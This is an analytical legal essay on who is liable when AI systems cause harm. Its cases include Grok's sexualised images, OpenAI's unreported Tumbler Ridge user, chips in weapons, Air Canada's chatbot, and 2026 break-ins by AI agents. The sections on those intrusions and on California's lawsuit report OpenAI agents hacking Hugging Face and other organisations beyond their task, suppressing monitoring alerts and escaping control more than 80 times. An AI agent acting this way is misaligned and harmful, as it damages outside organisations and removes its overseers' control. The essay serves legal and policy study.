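The result changes when the crime is what the defendant should have guarded against. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), young offenders on a training exercise slipped away at night while their guards slept, and damaged a yacht. Britain's highest court held that the government could be liable because the guards' job was to keep the offenders under control.

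To hold B responsible despite C's choice, D must prove the ordinary elements of negligence and show that B had a duty to guard against customers like C. Foreseeability is the easiest to prove, because any company that edits photographs of people should have expected this kind of misuse since early 2026.

The duty is harder to establish. American courts rarely require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else's crime, unless the defendant had a special relationship with the criminal or the victim, as a jailer has with a prisoner. That rule mainly protects bystanders, and B was more than a bystander because its own servers made the picture.

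A supplier is responsible for foreseeable misuse only if a precaution was available. Knife makers can foresee stabbings, but nobody knows how to make a knife that cuts meat but can't injure people. B, by contrast, can block one kind of picture and still sell the rest of its service.

B's best remaining argument may be that a filter would not have protected D, because C would have made the same image with another app. But every company with such an app could argue the same, and then none would have to install a filter. A court could reasonably consider how persistent C was, since most people who make these images on impulse probably give up when an app refuses.

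Makers of general-purpose tools usually win lawsuits over users' deliberate misuse. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty of care to people shot with illegally obtained guns, partly because the makers were far removed from the criminals. How well this reasoning applies to AI depends on what the supplier can still do after the sale.

| Product | Can the supplier see each use? | Can it block one use and allow the rest? | Can it withdraw the product? |
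|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife | No | No | Only if buyers return it |
| General-purpose chip | No | Rarely | No |
| Published model weights | No | Only until somebody removes the refusals | No |
| Model that A runs for B | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| B's app | Yes | Yes | Yes |

B's app is very unlike a knife. If A runs the model on its own servers, its position is similar to B's, although it may reasonably leave some checks to B, which knows the customers. If A learns that B has no filter and keeps supplying the model, it can hardly call C's request an independent event.

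### Grok: one group in every role

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) points out that xAI owns both Grok and X. The same corporate group therefore trained the model, ran the chatbot and published the results, so it had no supplier or business customer to blame.

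Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) cites an analysis that counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one day, some 160,000 in all. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that the research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of the images. These figures don't measure illegal images, since both could include a picture of a willing adult in a swimsuit. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

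X's answer was that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the consequences (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). X was right about the users, but there is also a good deal of evidence against the company. Vergnolle cites press reports of internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* alleges that xAI purposely gave Grok the ability to make explicit material and then built it into X. Singer, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, report that 35 state attorneys general accepted that "bad actors" were involved but still called some of the chatbot's behaviour "a feature, not a bug". If they can prove that, X's defence fails, because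 a company cannot blame only its users for behaviour it designed into its product.

The misuse also continued after it became public. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images when told that the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Those risks include misuse by users, so X can't just blame its users. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission ordered X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026 (The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*), and the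 case was still pending on 3 December.

The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. So far the Commission has fined only two companies under that Act, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. One was X, fined €120 million in December 2025 for unrelated breaches. The AI Act's new ban on intimate images came too late for pictures made in January, but on the day it took effect the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudifying apps off their services (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)).

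Ofcom, the British regulator, began investigating X on 12 January. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that in October, after X had fixed a fault in its age checks, Ofcom dropped the questions about protecting children from pornography to concentrate on illegal content. It had made no finding by then. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, and in serious cases ask a court to have the site blocked.

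Ofcom's powers depend on Grok being part of a social network. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the Online Safety Act treats an AI image that a user shares on such a network like any other post, but does not cover some chatbots that people use alone. Ofcom has warned that the law restricts the action it can take against standalone chatbots (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). If C made the image in B's app and never posted it, Ofcom might be able to do little for D.

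In the United States, California ordered xAI on 16 January to stop creating and distributing non-consensual sexual deepfakes (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). A week later, women depicted in such images filed a proposed class action, alleging that xAI had failed to install safeguards and chosen to profit (Bloomberg Government, *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, 2026). A judge has let them sue anonymously (Kim, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, 2026) and on 28 September refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Konnath, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, 2026).

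xAI has gone to court as well. It is suing Ashley St. Clair, an influencer, for breaking its terms of service by bringing her own Grok claim in New York, and a Texas judge refused to dismiss that suit in October (Clough (2026), in *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*). It also tried to block a Minnesota law against nudifying tools. A federal judge turned it down in September, although the US Justice Department had taken xAI's side (Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026)). Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) dislikes both the apps and the law, which it considers too broadly drafted. None of these American rulings decides whether xAI is liable for what its users asked for.

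### Tumbler Ridge: the user whom OpenAI did not report

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. According to the province's complaint, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the staff who reviewed the conversations thought she posed a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities. Managers declined because the case did not meet the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. OpenAI closed the account, but she kept using ChatGPT through a second one. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter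 regretting that the company had not alerted the police (Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026)).

Survivors, witnesses and bereaved families sued in California. Premier David Eby blamed 30 new suits filed in early September on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation (Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). On 21 September the province and the local school district filed their own. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* lists the claims as negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". The province is seeking the cost of a new school and a court order to prevent a repeat, and says that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the deaths.

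OpenAI argued in September that the cases belong in British Columbia, and in November it asked the court to dismiss all 41. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) sets out its arguments:

- It had no duty to warn anyone, because neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.
- ChatGPT is not a product and the First Amendment protects the conversations, as it has also argued over the Florida State University shooting.
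- The user's activity fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November, and none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

The reference to psychotherapists comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. OpenAI is right that it isn't a therapist. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge danger, whereas a company's reviewer reads text from a stranger who may be writing fiction. The plaintiffs' best reply is that OpenAI's reviewers did make a judgement, and that the company controlled the account and could act on that judgement. Courts would have to extend *Tarasoff* to accept this, and the absence of any mention of the school makes that harder, because California usually limits therapists' liability to threats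 against victims they could reasonably identify.

The claim about aiding the shooting looks weaker. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social networks which failed to remove Islamic State's accounts had not aided one of its attacks, because they had given it only the service they gave everyone. The plaintiffs can distinguish their case if they show that ChatGPT's own replies encouraged her. That would also help them on intervening cause, because a company can hardly call a crime unconnected if its own system urged it. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has called those replies a central issue. She is due to hear the argument that the cases belong in Canada on 17 December.

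Letting the user have a second account is hard to excuse, whatever she decides about a duty to call the police. According to the complaint, OpenAI held the user's name, email and internet addresses for both accounts. Keeping a banned person off the service would not have breached anyone's privacy.

### Should companies watch their users and report them?

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning a killing. A filter catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless users, or about 100,000 people. If human reviewers dismiss 99 per cent of the harmless cases and none of the real ones, the company will still report about 1,000 harmless people along with the 90 dangerous ones, a ratio of about 11 to 1.

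A wrong report can do serious damage. In 2021 Google reported a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account, according to a 2022 New York Times article. If a chatbot company reported users readily, police would visit the homes of crime writers and unhappy teenagers, and some of the teenagers would stop telling anyone how they felt.

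Existing law tends to require reporting but not monitoring. American providers must report child sexual abuse material they discover, but they don't have to search for it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life, and forbids governments from requiring general monitoring. It isn't settled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

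A company can avoid a duty that begins with knowledge by not looking, but such a duty still seems the best starting point for private conversations. If the complaint is accurate, it would have covered Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI had already looked. Requiring a threat to be "imminent" is sensible for an emergency call, but somebody who attacks a school eight months later would rarely meet that threshold. Requiring a report when trained reviewers find a credible threat to life would catch more such people but also lead to more wrong reports, so lawmakers would need to protect users against careless ones.

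OpenAI's privacy argument is weaker than the general one. Its own policy already allowed it to share users' data with the authorities to protect the public, though it left the decision to OpenAI. On 3 December, Judge Corley also ordered most of the conversations into the public record, finding that OpenAI had not shown that the federal law protecting stored communications applies to ChatGPT (CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). If that law doesn't apply, users' privacy depends largely on what each company promises.

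### When the developer publishes the weights

Suppose developer A publishes its model's weights online. A stranger removes the model's refusals and posts the altered version, and user C runs it at home. There is no deployer, nobody else can see what C types, and A cannot recall the copies. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that legal experts at a congressional event in October expected liability to be harder to establish both when several parties had modified an open model and when a user deliberately directed the wrongful act.

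The case for holding A liable starts with what A knows at release, which is that it is giving up every later chance to intervene. A refusal that anybody can remove in an afternoon is a poor precaution, so a careful developer would consider leaving nudity out of the training data, or not publishing the model. If A's responsibility ended when it lost control, developers could avoid responsibility by giving their models away.

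On the other hand, the stranger and C both made deliberate choices, and the stranger's version is in an important sense a different model. Open weights also let researchers examine a model and let people use one without sending private data to a company. A developer that earned nothing from the release could not easily insure against everything that followed and might stop publishing, while the anonymous stranger would pay nothing. The EU's product liability rules exempt non-commercial open-source software for similar reasons.

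Developer A's responsibility depends largely on how much misuse publishing its model adds. If 1,000 people would misuse the model and 900 of them would otherwise use a rival's free one, withholding it stops only 100. This is a strong defense when A's model is one of many similar ones, and a weak one when it is the first that can do something dangerous. A reasonable rule would judge A by what it could have found out before release, including by paying testers to try removing the model's refusals. A would not be responsible for a capability that a stranger added later. Under this rule, A might be liable for a model that readily makes sexual images after trivial changes. For a model that gives real help with biological weapons, liability would come too late, and only a ban on release would work.

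### A general-purpose chip in a weapon

In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three Ukrainian civilians. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, an opinion article drawing on The New York Times, reports that investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin in the wreckage. This is a small, non-military computer that is good at interpreting camera images. Human operators had sent the drone towards the area, but its onboard AI reportedly chose the target.

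Nvidia is much closer to the knife maker than B is. The same chip could guide a warehouse robot, and Nvidia can't see or stop what the drone's software is doing. Making it pay for every misuse would in effect tax warehouse robots to compensate for war crimes. The people who built, bought and launched the drone had far more control over where it went.

A chip maker has some control over who buys its products. If it knew that a distributor was passing chips to Russian arms makers and kept supplying that distributor, the drone strike would be the risk it had ignored. Nothing in the published account suggests that Nvidia knew this. Investigators would need to trace the chip from the wreckage back through each seller, but the traders in the middle have reason to keep poor records.

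## Who answers when an AI agent does harm that nobody ordered?

C chose to make the picture of D, and the operators chose to launch the drone. But an AI agent can cause harm that nobody behind it chose. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. Suppose B adds an agent to its app, and C, this time meaning no harm, asks it to design a leaving card for D and email it to the office. The agent puts D's face on a naked body and sends the picture to forty colleagues. C didn't ask for that, and nobody at A or B knew it was happening.

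### The airline that disowned its chatbot

A simple version of this problem reached a Canadian tribunal in 2024. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund.

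In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". She found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

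The ruling is well known, but it is a small-claims decision that binds no court, and Air Canada gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked. Rivers found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Liability was therefore not automatic, and an airline with good evidence of careful testing might have had a defence. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. D could not rely on the ruling directly, because D is not B's customer and did not act on anything that B's agent said.

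### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents internally. Investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had acted without human direction and had recognised that the attack fell outside their assigned task, according to the Common Dreams opinion article *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*.

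Other intrusions came to light afterwards. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a review by the law firm Dickinson Wright, lists an intrusion into an Australian government website containing health information, attempts on two US government bodies, and a May attack on the software package registry RubyGems. Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged that their systems hacked into other companies, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic's evaluations had been misconfigured.

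| Incident | Who trained the model | Who ran the agents | Who was on the receiving end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot, 2022 | Not established | Air Canada | Its own customer |
| RubyGems, May 2026 | OpenAI, according to independent researchers (OpenAI is investigating) | OpenAI, if the researchers are right | The registry and its users |
| Australian government website, June 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI, which has apologised | The Australian government |
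| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI, in an internal test | Another AI company |
| Intrusions disclosed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, or a firm testing for it | Three outside organisations |

A developer that tests its own agents is developer, deployer and user at once. Legal experts quoted by The Indian Express think this makes it easier to assign responsibility for harm during testing, since no careless customer could be to blame. They add that this is a little harder if the developer runs the tests through an outside firm.

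Suppose company A hires a firm to test an agent, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers. The firm ran the agent, so it is liable if it set up the test carelessly. A company is usually not liable for a contractor's carelessness, though it would be for an employee's. But A would be liable for its own carelessness if it knew that the agent tended to attack outside systems and did not warn the firm. American courts also make an exception for especially dangerous work, so a company can't escape liability by hiring someone else to do it.

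### What would reasonable care have been?

The most obvious claim is negligence, but its weak point is the standard of care, because there is no agreed list of what a careful developer does before setting hundreds of agents to work on a hard task. Ryan Calo told The Indian Express that foreseeability may be difficult to prove when a model shows a harmful behaviour for the first time.

*Law at the Speed of AI* points out that liability depends on whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh, and a boy knocked one in. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion that followed, but the defendant was liable because it was foreseeable that a child would get burned. On this reasoning, B could be liable without having foreseen a leaving card if it knew that its app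 sometimes undresses people. Published incidents also add to the harms that later developers ought to foresee.

The RubyGems attack and the Australian intrusion came before the Hugging Face incident, but they would count against OpenAI there only if it knew or should have known about them by July. OpenAI employees had raised security concerns during testing and the company ignored them, according to New York Times reporting republished by The Indian Express. If that is right, it is probably the strongest evidence of negligence so far.

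Human supervision is an unpromising standard. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that agents do so much so quickly that detailed supervision is often impossible and companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). A court would do better to ask what the agents could access. The opinion article in Common Dreams recommends isolated environments, limited credentials and human approval for high-impact actions, and a judge could check for each of these without understanding the model.

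Even with a clear standard, negligence law would leave two gaps. American courts often refuse damages for purely financial loss, which may include much of what a hacked company spends investigating the breach. A company that took reasonable care also owes nothing, even if its agent caused harm. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

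### Whose intent counts?

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and lets victims with losses of at least $5,000 sue. Dickinson Wright notes that such laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to attribute to a company that did not know its agent was breaking in.

A company's intent is normally the intent of the people who work for it, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the attack. The agents recognized that they were outside their task, which looks like a guilty mind, but prosecutors can't charge software, and no settled rule treats a model's conclusions as its owner's knowledge. An Australian official quoted by The Indian Express said that liability must be traced to the intent of whoever "created or directed the agent". Taken literally, this would leave nobody liable for the intrusion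 into his government's website.

Prosecutors could look for intent at an earlier point. American courts treat people who deliberately avoid confirming an obvious fact as if they knew it. A developer that kept running the same agents in the same conditions after they had broken into ten companies would struggle to claim that the eleventh break-in was a surprise. Intent is also easy to find when people direct the attack, since they are ordinary criminals using AI as a tool. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that at the September hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described a model that had guided attackers into a water facility's control network.

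The same gap affects D. The English offence of creating a sexual image requires somebody to create it intentionally, so C would commit no crime over the leaving card, even if intentionally creating the same picture would have been one.

### Is the agent an employee or a tool?

If a designer on B's staff sent the nude card in the course of the job, B could be vicariously liable. An AI agent seems similar to such a designer, but the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense.

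Dickinson Wright argues that classifying AI agents as tools works against companies, because no company can claim that a tool acted outside the scope of its work. That is true, but companies still aren't liable for everything a tool does. A driver whose brakes fail without warning, for example, isn't liable unless the driver was at fault. The classification therefore takes away one of the company's defenses, but also the victim's simplest claim. A company that replaces its designers with agents could end up with less liability for the same work, which is the incentive Bruce Schneier objected to in the case of AI-written answers.

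Courts could close the gap by asking whether a person who did what the agent did would have committed a wrong and, if so, holding the operator liable as an employer would be. This test is easy to apply to hacking and nude pictures, but harder to apply to mistakes no person would make, such as sending the same email 50,000 times.

Contract law already has a rule for a similar problem. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an "electronic agent" can bind its user to a contract that no human reviewed. If C's agent orders 10,000 leaving cards, C probably has to pay for them.

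### Liability without fault

Strict liability would avoid arguments about care and intent. American courts impose it on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, that are not in common use and pose a serious risk even when everyone is careful. OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack "evidence that, without proper safeguards", capable agents can work around technical controls (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). This puts a developer in an awkward position, because arguing that safeguards would have worked comes close to admitting negligence, while arguing that none could have worked supports strict liability.

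The doctrine has two weak points here. It is meant for risks of physical harm, which covers an agent that shuts down a hospital but not one that copies a database or humiliates D. It is also meant for uncommon activities, and millions of people use AI agents. A plaintiff could answer that the relevant activity is much narrower: testing models with advanced hacking skills in an environment from which they can reach the internet, which few companies do.

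*Law at the Speed of AI* treats strict liability for whoever deploys an agent as an open question, and warns that it would deter people from using agents at all unless there were a practical way to manage and insure the risk. Strict liability for dangerous tests is partly meant to deter some of them, as the earlier comparison with negligence showed, but deterring people from using an agent that books meeting rooms would be a loss.

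Product liability is a poorer fit than it sounds. Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the September hearing, says of agents that "at the end of the day, they're a product" (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). But the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI had never sold. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as "released", but OpenAI's lawyers would dispute that word. B's card-making agent, which B offers to the public, is a much better candidate for product liability.

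### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, chose claims that avoid most of these difficulties. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the case as the first state lawsuit specifically over the cyberattacks. The complaint names OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders that let the state add defendants later.

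The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other people's systems without authorisation and misled the public about the safety of its testing. The state does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive, because a practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to mislead the public. As evidence, Bonta cites OpenAI's report in October that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

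The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK, the state argues that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the risk to companies, public bodies and people online. Because this argument weighs risk against social value, even a complete victory would set a risk limit, not a red line.

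The weak point of the public nuisance claim is that a break-in at one company mainly harms that company, and the state has to show a danger to the public at large. American courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law reaches. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling against paint makers that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was poisonous, a precedent that helps Bonta because he is suing in California. Four years later Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that public nuisance law did not extend to selling a lawful product.

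The state wants an injunction, restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a civil penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. How much that comes to depends on what a violation is:

| If the court counts | Violations | Penalty for the two named defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 80 incidents | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
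| Each of a million Californians whom a safety claim misled | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The third row is hypothetical, but its method has precedent. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, counting each misleading communication separately. The allegations about misleading statements may therefore cost OpenAI more than the attack.

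Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to International Business Times UK, OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, and an agent can escape control without entering anybody else's system. The figure is not a rate, since it comes without the number of tests. It may also be too low, because a company can only report the failures it notices.

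OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading AI companies have found (AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026)). He pointed to published technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents act against instructions. That other companies have found the same problem is not a strong legal defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Hardly any tug company supplied radios, but Learned Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be careless.

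Bonta's case relies heavily on what OpenAI disclosed, so other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less, although the complaint also accuses OpenAI of too little transparency. American rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove earlier carelessness, so that defendants are not afraid to make repairs. The rules don't protect a candid report on what went wrong. Legislators could extend similar protection to incident reports, but a company should not escape liability for its conduct by reporting it.

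When Bonta filed the suit, no court had decided whether OpenAI had broken the law or created a nuisance.

### Florida, a nonprofit and the FTC

Florida had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June, before the attack. The state's ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The original complaint concerned ChatGPT's effect on its users. In late September Florida also asked for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. No American statute requires such approval, so a judge who granted the order would in effect create a licensing system for one company.

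Company officers are usually liable only for wrongs they took part in or authorised, so Florida's claim against Altman will also need evidence of what he knew and decided.

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-crime statute and its Unfair Competition Law. The computer-crime statute lets the owner of the affected computer or data sue, but LASST was not the company the agents hacked. The Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. Since 2023, a California organisation has been able to meet that condition by showing that it diverted its own resources to counter the practice it is challenging, which is probably LASST's best route. OpenAI is contesting the suit and points out that it slowed development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards.

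The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into harm to consumers became public the next day. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices without showing that anyone intended to hack. The Alabama Attorney General had announced a subpoena in August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). According to Dickinson Wright, Florida's request and LASST's suit were both still pending in early November.

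### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October to address the intent problem. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to two groups.

| | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Running an agent that causes hacking damage or loss | Failing to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking |
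| State of mind | "Knowingly" runs an agent that "recklessly" causes the damage | Knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
| Consequences | Criminal and civil liability | Criminal and civil liability |

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to block either group from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit a hacking offence. Hawley has said his plan would increase criminal penalties, and Murphy has said the heads of big AI companies would face prison.

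The operator's half is hard to interpret. Recklessness means taking a known risk, and it is unclear how an agent, rather than a person, could be reckless. It also matters what the operator has to know. If knowing that the agent is running is enough, a dentist whose booking agent breaks into a supplier's database could be prosecuted. 葉 reports a stricter requirement, that the operator must know the agent will cause the damage, and hardly any operator would know that. Hawley was clearer in his newspaper article on the plan, where he wrote that users would be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way".

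Almost every leading developer already meets the condition that its AI be able to hack, and OpenAI has said publicly that Astra can. Liability would therefore depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable, the same question that makes negligence difficult, but with prison as a possible penalty. "Had reason to know" is a standard of carelessness, and American criminal law usually requires more than that to imprison someone. There are exceptions, such as *United States v. Park* (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 over rats in a warehouse although he had delegated the cleaning.

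The bill is a particular problem for developers that publish their models' weights. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model, so a prosecutor might argue that no safeguard on one is reasonable. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defence and transparency. Drafters could address these developers' difficulty by requiring safeguards to be judged as of the time of release, but developers would then have little reason to care what happened later.

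The political obstacle may be larger than any of these. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation as a brake on American technology, and the White House prefers voluntary commitments. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his own party. But the idea that developers are liable for their agents has supporters as different as Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, though they could still disagree about this bill.

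The bill also covers only hacking. B's agent sent the nude card from an email account that C had given it, which isn't hacking, so neither B nor A would be liable under the bill. D might gain more from the CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan proposed a week later to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That would help D sue A, but D would most want to sue B, which ran the agent and chose what it could send.

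## Can contracts and insurance move the cost to someone else?

If D sued B over the leaving card, B would try to pass the cost to A under their contract, or to an insurer. The contract can decide which of the two companies pays. But D never signed it, so it can't remove D's claim or force D into private arbitration.

### What the model providers' terms do

Contracts between model providers and their business customers divide the cost mainly through warranties, caps and indemnities. A warranty is a promise about how well the service will work. A cap limits what one company can recover from the other. An indemnity obliges one company to pay when an outsider sues the other.

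Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's *Business Terms*, in a version that OpenAI may since have replaced, are broadly similar.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the output | No promise of accuracy, and the customer decides whether a person should check | No promise of accuracy, and the customer is "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" |
| An outsider alleges infringement of intellectual property | Anthropic pays if the customer paid for the service and kept to the terms | OpenAI pays, unless the claim arises from the customer's input, changes or own app |
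| An outsider sues over something else | The customer pays if the claim relates to what it or its users put in, or to banned uses | The customer pays if the claim relates to its own app, its input or a breach of the terms |
| Cap on other liability | The last 12 months' fees | The last 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Does the cap apply to indemnities? | No | No |

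According to Reworked, every major provider of AI to businesses refuses to guarantee accuracy, and most cap damages at a year's fees.

Meta seems to have gone further. Dickinson Wright reported in November 2026 that one of the biggest AI companies had updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The law firm did not name the company, but the description fits Meta, whose new terms put responsibility for AI errors entirely on customers, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. A business that disagreed could only stop using Meta's products commercially. *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) reported on 10 November that Meta had paused its updated business terms. The pause gives customers limited relief, because the 2024 terms that the update was meant to replace already require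 them to "indemnify and hold us harmless" against claims related to their services or content, according to ConductAtlas.

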